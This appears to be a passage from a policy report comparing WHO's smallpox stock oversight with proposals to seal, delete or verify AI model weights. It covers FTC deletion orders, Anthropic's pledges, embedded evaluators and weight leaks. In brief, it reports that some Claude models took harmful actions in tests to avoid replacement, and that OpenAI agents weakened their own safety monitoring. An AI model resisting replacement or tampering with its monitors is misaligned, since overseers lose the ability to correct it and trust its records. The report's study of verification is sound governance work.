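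Inspectors knew about the Birmingham laboratory, so they could have checked Bedson's statement against its records. The accident also strengthened WHO's case for keeping the virus in fewer places. By 1981 only four countries still held it: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and South Africa. The United Kingdom then sent its stock to the United States, and South Africa destroyed its own. That left stocks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved the Moscow collection to VECTOR, a research center at Koltsovo in Siberia.

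WHO mostly relied on the other laboratories' own statements that they had got rid of their samples. Kathleen Sebelius, then the US health secretary, wrote in 2011 that nobody had ever tried to verify those statements. She had a reason to emphasize the doubt, since she was arguing for keeping the American stock. But it was justified, because a laboratory that sterilized one tube and kept another would have sent WHO the same letter as an honest one.

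Even honest laboratories could have overlooked samples. If each of the 73 or so laboratories that gave up the virus had an independent 99 percent chance of finding every sample it owned, the chance that all of them succeeded would have been only about 48 percent.

### What the inspectors check

A 2007 resolution of the World Health Assembly requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years and publish the results, with sensitive details removed. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts usually visit during the annual maintenance shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory. They can then enter areas that are hard to reach when people are working with live virus.

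| Site | Published inspections since 2009 | Longest gap | Latest inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, Atlanta | 8 | 3 years 2 months | 27 April–1 May 2026 |
| VECTOR, Koltsovo | 7 | 4 years 8 months | 3–8 November 2025 |

The average interval between inspections has been about two and a half years. The longest gap was at VECTOR, from February 2019 to October 2023. WHO postponed a visit there because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and then again because inspectors were not available.

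WHO's report (2018) on the May 2017 inspection in Atlanta shows what such a visit involves. The team spent one of its five days touring the high-containment laboratory, its machinery, the long-term store and a hospital unit for exposed staff. Only two inspectors could enter the long-term store. The team examined logbooks and a new electronic inventory that automatically records every change and that American regulators also check once a year. Inspectors also picked a past transfer of material and watched security footage of it to see whether staff had followed the written procedure.

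Two people from VECTOR attended as observers, so that staff at each repository could see that both were treated equally. The observers had to leave when the inspectors held private discussions. Rivals could copy this practice cheaply in a nuclear or AI agreement.

Most of the findings concerned safety. For example, trainees had signed their training records but trainers had not always signed them, and some air filters were missing from the maintenance schedule. The inspectors found nothing that required immediate correction and gave the CDC 30 days to propose improvements. The laboratory was closed for maintenance, so the inspectors did not see anyone work with the virus. WHO stated that the CDC remained responsible for safe storage.

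These inspections provide reasonable evidence that the declared stock is well guarded. They are weaker evidence that nobody has copied it, since the team visits the site for about five days at intervals of two years or more. The team does not search the rest of the country for other samples.

### How scientists get permission to use the virus

Any project with live virus needs WHO's approval. WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, set up in 1999, reviews the proposals. Its other duties include overseeing the inspections and the distribution of the virus's DNA (WHO, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*).

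The committee's workload is small. WHO (2022) reported that at the time of the committee's November 2021 meeting, VECTOR had 120 strains and five approved projects, while the CDC had 360 samples from different cases and seven projects. The CDC had used live virus 28 times that year, 25 of them to develop antibody treatments. The CDC also reported that a storage freezer had failed in April. Staff moved the samples to another freezer, returned them in August and informed WHO in writing.

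Scientists are supposed to use the smallpox virus only when no substitute will work. VECTOR's researchers had tested 400 compounds on related, less dangerous viruses, and they proposed testing only the 15 most promising on smallpox.

Other laboratories may have only pieces of the virus's DNA. Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the committee had proposed letting them work with fragments of up to 20 percent of the genome. The WHO rules on variola DNA, last revised in January 2016, limit each laboratory to 20 percent of the genome. These fragments let outside scientists develop diagnostic tests without access to the virus.

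The committee has a conflict of interest because the two repositories have permanent representatives on it, who help advise WHO on whether the repositories' own research should continue. The People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, complained that the number and scope of projects were growing in 2011, although a major review that year had effectively found the research nearly complete. Its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* argued that the number of active projects should have been declining toward zero. Twelve projects were still active ten years later.

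### What the oversight missed

The most serious failure occurred in the Soviet Union, one of the two countries WHO trusted with the virus. While WHO was gathering declarations and overseeing the official collection in Moscow, the Soviet government was secretly developing and producing smallpox as a weapon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program who moved to the United States in 1992, later described a military stockpile of many tonnes. Historians cannot confirm all of his figures, but other insiders also described the smallpox work.

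VECTOR, one of the program's laboratories, had no permission to keep the virus when British and American experts visited in January 1991. They reported that a junior employee told them staff had been working with smallpox, and that senior staff then tried to deny it. Even a perfect inventory of the freezers in Moscow would not have revealed this work. The episode supports interviewing staff, although the disclosure came after the program had been running for many years.

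The United States had an undeclared stock too. On 1 July 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that employees had found vials labeled "variola" in an unused part of a storage room on its campus near Washington. The vials probably dated from the 1950s, and tests showed that some of the virus was still infectious. For thirty years the United States had declared that its only stock was in Atlanta. That declaration was incomplete, although as far as anyone knows, nobody had lied.

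Destroying the vials took almost eight months. WHO wanted someone to observe the destruction, usually by video from outside the room, but the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had stretched its staff, and nobody with the necessary clearance was available locally. The vials were sterilized under WHO supervision in February 2015. An agreement on AI would also need enough inspectors on call, because someone could copy the weights during any delay.

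Labels can also raise false alarms. In 2021 a worker found vials marked "smallpox" in a freezer at a Merck facility in Pennsylvania, but they contained vaccinia, the related virus used in the vaccine. Inspectors who found a file with the name of a banned model would likewise need to check whether its contents matched its label. They could do this faster than a laboratory can identify a virus, by comparing the file's fingerprint with the original's or by running the model.

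### Decades of postponed destruction

WHO first recommended destroying the remaining smallpox stocks in 1986. It later set a date of 30 December 1993, which it postponed to June 1999 and then to 2002. The World Health Assembly's 2002 resolution, reproduced by the National Library of Medicine, set no new date and allowed "further, temporary, retention" until research had progressed far enough for members to agree on one. They have not agreed on one since. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus and planned another review for 2029 or sooner.

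Supporters of destruction argue mainly that the virus could escape or be stolen. Kreeger reported in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that a ten-member WHO committee unanimously judged that the risks of biological warfare and accidents outweighed the benefits of research. The Birmingham accident had already shown the danger, and in 2019 a gas explosion at VECTOR injured a worker, although it was not near the virus store. Scientists could often use alternatives to the live virus, and doctors would not need the stocks to respond to an outbreak, since the vaccine is made from vaccinia.

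Supporters of keeping the virus answer that scientists need it to develop drugs and tests. No patients have smallpox, so researchers cannot use ordinary clinical trials to test whether a drug works against it. WHO's committee concluded in 2023 that live virus was still essential, including for diagnostic tests and for finishing the genetic sequencing of the samples, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024).

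The scientific case for retention has narrowed, however. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* notes that by 2019 the committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine development beyond the studies it had already approved, and that its members disagreed about whether diagnostics required it. The committee still considered live virus necessary for developing new drugs. Regulators had approved two, tecovirimat and brincidofovir, by the end of 2021, but the committee wanted more, partly because a virus can become resistant to a drug.

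The more lasting disagreement is about hidden stocks. Let *h* be the chance of an outbreak from a source outside the two repositories, *b* the number of lives that further research would save in such an outbreak, and *a* the expected number of deaths from an accident or theft at the repositories. If saving lives is the only aim, keeping the virus is worthwhile if

*h* × *b* > *a*.

Nobody can estimate these numbers well, but no inspection can reduce *h* to zero, so a government that wants to keep its stock can always argue that someone else may have one. Researchers have also made a related virus from synthetic DNA, so destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone.

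Mutual suspicion makes destruction harder still. In 2014, when Russia and the United States were at odds over Ukraine, The Independent questioned whether either could trust the other not to keep a secret stock. While both countries hold official stocks, a secret one is somewhat less valuable, because each can already study the virus and prepare defenses. If both destroyed their official stocks, a country that had secretly kept some of the virus would have an advantage.

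The same reasoning favors sealing AI models over deleting them in some cases. If both sides keep a sealed model, a side that cheats gains less from a hidden copy, because the other side could reopen its own model after discovering the violation. But this deters cheating only if the honest side can reopen its model quickly, and a seal that opens quickly is less useful for preventing a race.

### Inspections after the American withdrawal

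The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to *U.S. Withdrawal from WHO Signals Shift in Global Health and Biodefense Posture* (Shaw, 2026). President Trump had started the process a year earlier, which put the inspections in doubt. *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (Talk With Rattan, 2025) reported that the US health department said only that it was complying with the order to withdraw, and that WHO still had an inspection scheduled for May 2026.

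The withdrawal has not ended outside oversight in Atlanta, since the inspection went ahead about three months later. WHO (2026) reported that the CDC still met international safety and security standards and that nothing needed immediate correction, but asked for a plan to improve some areas. Russia also admitted inspectors in November 2025, despite the war in Ukraine.

It is encouraging that both countries still cooperate, but the arrangement places little burden on them. The inspectors stay for a few days, learn nothing of much commercial value and do not visit suspected secret sites. The rules also come from Assembly resolutions, not a treaty. The United States could refuse the next inspection, due in 2028, and it no longer has a vote in the body that decides what should happen to the virus.

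An AI agreement would require much more intrusive access to something far more valuable, so negotiators should not expect governments to accept it as easily. But they could keep the inspectors separate from any broader organization that a government might want to leave. A short agreement covering only the sealed models could then survive a dispute over other matters.

### How far a sealed model resembles the virus

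WHO had to reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox virus to two before it could build a workable inspection system. A developer would likewise have to gather its backups, checkpoints and modified versions before sealing a model, and it could easily overlook some. The NIH vials sat in storage for decades because nobody was looking for them. A forgotten backup could last just as long in a cloud account or on a former employee's drive.

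Negotiators should make such discoveries easy to report. A developer that finds an old checkpoint could have, say, a week to hand it over without penalty, provided the access logs show no sign that it was used. If the developer faced severe punishment for an honest mistake, it would have a reason to delete the file quietly, and inspectors would lose the chance to find out who else had copied it.

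**Approval of each use.** A committee can examine twelve research projects carefully, but not thousands of requests a day. For a sealed model, it would therefore have to approve project plans in advance, as suggested earlier. VECTOR's selection of 15 compounds from 400 suggests another rule, under which researchers would try every question on a weaker model first and use the sealed one only if the weaker model failed.

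The people who want to use a sealed model should not also decide whether to permit its use. The committee that reviews smallpox research needs the researchers' expertise, and an AI committee would likewise need the developer's advice. But it could hear that advice and then vote without the developer's representatives.

WHO's 20 percent limit has no good equivalent for a model. An agreement could let outside researchers study a small part of the weights, much as outside laboratories can study fragments of the virus's DNA. But the model's answers are the greater worry, because someone could train another model on them (distillation) without having any of the weights.

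Growing more smallpox virus requires a laboratory and trained staff and risks infection, whereas copying a terabyte of model weights takes minutes and carries no such risk. Inspecting a sealed model every two years would therefore be much too infrequent. The model would need continuous protection, such as cameras, seals and a split key, with inspections mainly to check that these still worked.

Research can also use up a virus sample. The CDC said in 2021 that earlier projects had used up about 70 of its samples. Using a model does not change it, so counting the copies in the vault does not show how much anyone has used them.

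**Decay.** The Atlanta laboratory stores its virus above liquid nitrogen, and the freezer failure in 2021 shows that even a good store needs maintenance. But the NIH vials show that neglect does not reliably destroy the virus. Drives also fail, sometimes after only a few years without power, so the custodians of a sealed model would occasionally have to copy it to new drives. They can do this without exposing the weights if the file is encrypted and the key stays split.

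Most countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox around 1980, so fewer people are immune each year and an escaped virus could spread more easily. A sealed model, by contrast, may matter less over time as defenses improve and newer models surpass it, which would make it reasonable to reconsider the seal after a fixed period. But a model that could help someone build a weapon would still be dangerous even if better models existed, so the review should test the model's abilities against current defenses as well as consider its age.

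Retraining a model is the counterpart of synthesizing the smallpox virus. A developer that seals or deletes its weights but keeps the data, code and experienced staff can train a similar model, so inspectors would still have to monitor new training runs. If others learn to train an equally capable model cheaply, keeping the original sealed will achieve little.

Nobody can sell access to smallpox virus, and a government gains little from using it openly beyond research on defenses. A powerful AI model could earn its owner billions of dollars and help its country's military, so the owner has much stronger reasons to cheat or to press for a longer list of permitted uses.

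Countries without the virus have an interest in the research too. In 2024 WHO's members noted that it had helped in the response to mpox, a related disease, and said that its benefits should be accessible to everyone, according to WHO's *Progress reports*. But WHO did not give the vaccine MVA-BN its formal quality approval, which helps poorer countries obtain a vaccine, until September 2024, more than two years after it first declared an mpox emergency. Countries without a sealed AI model would probably demand access to its benefits too. If only the United States and China could use such models for medicine, others would have more reason to build their own.

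The history of the destruction dates also suggests deciding carefully what happens if the parties cannot agree. The smallpox virus stays in storage until members reach a consensus to destroy it. An AI agreement could instead require the verifier to destroy its shares of the key on a fixed date unless both sides decide to extend the seal. That would prevent endless postponement, but an owner who expected to lose the model on that date would have a stronger reason to hide a copy before the sealing.

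## The record so far: orders and pledges about real AI models

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered several companies to destroy AI models. Its main proof of compliance is a sworn statement from the company. WHO similarly relied mostly on laboratories' word when they gave up their smallpox samples. AI developers have also started making promises about their weights, and a few outsiders now work in the developers' offices, where they could check some of those promises.

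### Orders to destroy a model

Lawyers call the forced deletion of models trained on wrongly obtained data *algorithmic disgorgement*. Such a model still reflects the data after the company deletes the data itself, so the company has to delete the model too, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the first use to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. The order covered any algorithms that came even partly from that data. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy, so the case showed little about how a working company would comply.

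A better example is Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition software. In January 2021 it settled with the FTC, whose *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete the affected models and confirm this in writing, under penalty of perjury. A year later the company had to send a second sworn report, describing in detail whether and how it was complying.

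The order applied to any models "developed in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information. Negotiators of an AI agreement could use the same wording, because it would also cover checkpoints and modified versions of a model. It would less clearly cover a second model distilled from the first model's answers, since the second model's developer might never have used the original data.

To follow up, FTC staff could demand more sworn reports and records, due within ten days, interview anyone at the company who agreed to talk, and pose as customers or suppliers. Everalbum also had to keep a list of everyone whose work related to the order, which an investigator could use to decide whom to interview.

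Even so, the order did not require anyone to watch the deletion or examine the company's computers, and the FTC does not appear to have announced any such inspection. Everalbum itself decided which files the order covered and had three months to delete them unsupervised. The order also did not require Everalbum to trace copies that its business customers might hold.

Everalbum could keep a model it had been ordered to delete if a court or government agency required it as evidence, provided it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. The same exception would cause trouble in an AI agreement, because leading AI developers face many lawsuits over their training data and could often be legally required to preserve a model they had agreed to delete. Negotiators could require the developer to seal such a copy until the case ended.

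Two later orders followed the same pattern. In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled charges that its Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any algorithms built from it. In December 2023 the drugstore chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It also had to delete the images and the models derived from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

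In both cases the company confirmed the deletion in writing. The FTC also required Rite Aid to hire independent assessors to examine its information security, but it did not ask them to check that the models had been deleted.

The FTC may now be losing interest in the remedy. The legal news service Law360 reports that data deletion was common in settlements under the FTC's former chair, Lina Khan, including those with General Motors and Amazon. A more recent settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas requires no deletion. FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that all options were still available but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

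### What an oath is worth

A false statement to the FTC can lead to prosecution for perjury and to civil penalties. In 2021 the maximum civil penalty was $43,792 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation could count as a separate violation. Hiding a model for a year could cost a company about $16 million. At a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty would be about $800,000.

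That might deter a small company from keeping an old face recognition model. It would hardly matter to a developer whose model earns billions of dollars, although the executive who signs the statement might worry more about prison. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel describe destroying models as a very significant cost for a company, and that cost also gives the company a reason to keep a copy.

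Sworn statements still suit the FTC's goal of stopping companies from profiting from the data reasonably well. Everalbum could profit from a forbidden model only by using it in a product, where employees, customers and competitors might notice. If someone kept a dangerous model for a secret weapons project, there would be no customers to notice it.

### A promise to keep weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of any model it used heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Some users become attached to a particular model, and researchers may want to study old ones. Anthropic also thinks, more speculatively, that models might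 have interests of their own.

Anthropic interviews each model before retiring it and keeps the transcript with the weights. In the pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses included a request for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

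The pledge includes no outside check, but one would be easy to add. Anthropic could give an outsider a hash commitment to a model's weights while the model is still in service. Years later, the outsider could visit Anthropic's premises and run the random-block test described for sealed files.

Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, according to its *Model deprecations*. If it does, former users could make a rougher check by comparing a model's answers with ones they had saved.

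The pledge would help inspectors under an agreement, because they would know that at least one copy of each old model exists and could start their inventory there. But it also means that the number of models someone has to guard grows every year, and an order to delete one would force Anthropic to break the pledge. Sealing the model instead would avoid that conflict.

Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. If it went bankrupt, its creditors might want to sell the weights, so an agreement would have to specify who would take custody of them. As a small precaution of this kind, the Everalbum order required Everalbum to notify the FTC within 14 days of any bankruptcy filing.

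### A promise to wait 14 days

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors.

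The 14-day wait is a small example of a permitted-use rule. Staff may use the model for other purposes, such as safety research, but not for capabilities research, so an outsider checking compliance would have to find out how they used it. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training has ended. The end date matters because researchers could start using a late checkpoint before the 14 days officially began.

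Access controls would probably provide the best evidence, because judging the purpose of every request is hard. Anthropic could block every team that works on capabilities from using the new model, and an assessor could check the settings and try to log in from one of those teams' accounts. The company could also give the assessor a hash commitment to each late checkpoint and a record of who had loaded it. Some people would still work on both safety and capabilities, so the assessor would need to read a sample of their requests.

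Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. The delay would be easier to verify than the 14-day wait, because a large training run is hard to hide.

The delay that is easier to check may matter less, though. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because other research would continue, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait for every new model while AI was automating AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

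These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the company keeps its promise, which outsiders cannot yet confirm. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. A longer wait would give a company more reason to break the rule, but it would also give a verifier more time to notice.

### Assessors inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, are the people best placed to check such promises. Amodei (2026) called for them in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legally requiring all leading AI companies to have them.

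The first partner Anthropic announced, on September 18, was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators can observe models during training, question employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund their work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

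On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists conditions for evaluators, including that they should not own shares in the company they assess. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make METR redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication.

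OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organizations.

| Arrangement | Date | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Announced October 15, 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Announced mid-November 2026 | Agreed separately with each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
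| External auditors under the White House accord | Companies to hire them by December 31, 2026 | Whether the company's safety controls work | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board |

The accord in the last row is a two-page document that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on September 29. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirements.

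The companies agreed on deadlines at a White House meeting in early December. They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

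The controls concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems. An auditor could satisfy those terms without counting copies of a model's weights. The company also chooses and hires the auditor, an arrangement that rival governments would be unlikely to accept from each other.

### What access has revealed

Outsiders have already learned things from confidential material that they could not have learned from public reports. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human wishes was low. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public risk report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than a verifier would have concluded from the public evidence alone.

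A second case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August the company said publicly that the speedup was not yet twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

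Readers could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and indicate which ones relied on redacted evidence.

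This could work well for a domestic regulator, since the law could give its staff the unredacted version. A foreign government would have to trust METR's judgment, and China is unlikely to trust an American nonprofit that works in an American company's offices. The US and China could adopt the same rule for a joint team of inspectors, who would publish their conclusions, say whether those conclusions depended on secret evidence, and keep the evidence on site.

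None of this work involved searching for hidden copies of a model. Six people with access to internal tools could examine storage inventories, logs of who had read a checkpoint, and the settings that limit its use, and they could ask employees about copies. They would be much more likely than an outsider to notice a careless or widely known violation, but they would probably miss a copy that an engineer had taken home on a drive before they arrived.

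Assessors also depend on the company's records, which AI models may be able to alter. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring in two cases. A restricted model should therefore have no way to change or switch off the logs that assessors use.

### Weights that nobody could recall

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people were sharing the files directly from their own computers, so Meta could not remove them all. Within about two weeks of the leak, a programmer released software that could run a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop.

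A developer can lose control of a model just as quickly by publishing it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released the weights of WizardLM-2 and withdrew them within about a day because they had skipped a required test for offensive output. Users who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them elsewhere.

Even if Microsoft had truthfully sworn that it had deleted every copy it held, anyone who looked for the model could still have found it. An FTC-style order works only while the company alone holds the weights. In Meta's case, a leak by one of the many people with approved access was enough to end that.

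A leaked model with a trillion weights would be harder for the public to use, because few people own a server that can run it at full size. Compressing it to four bits per weight would halve the one-terabyte file to about 500 gigabytes, and a single server with eight of the 141-gigabyte chips described earlier could then run two copies. Controlling access to chips would therefore keep the model from most hobbyists, but not from a company or criminal group that can rent one server.
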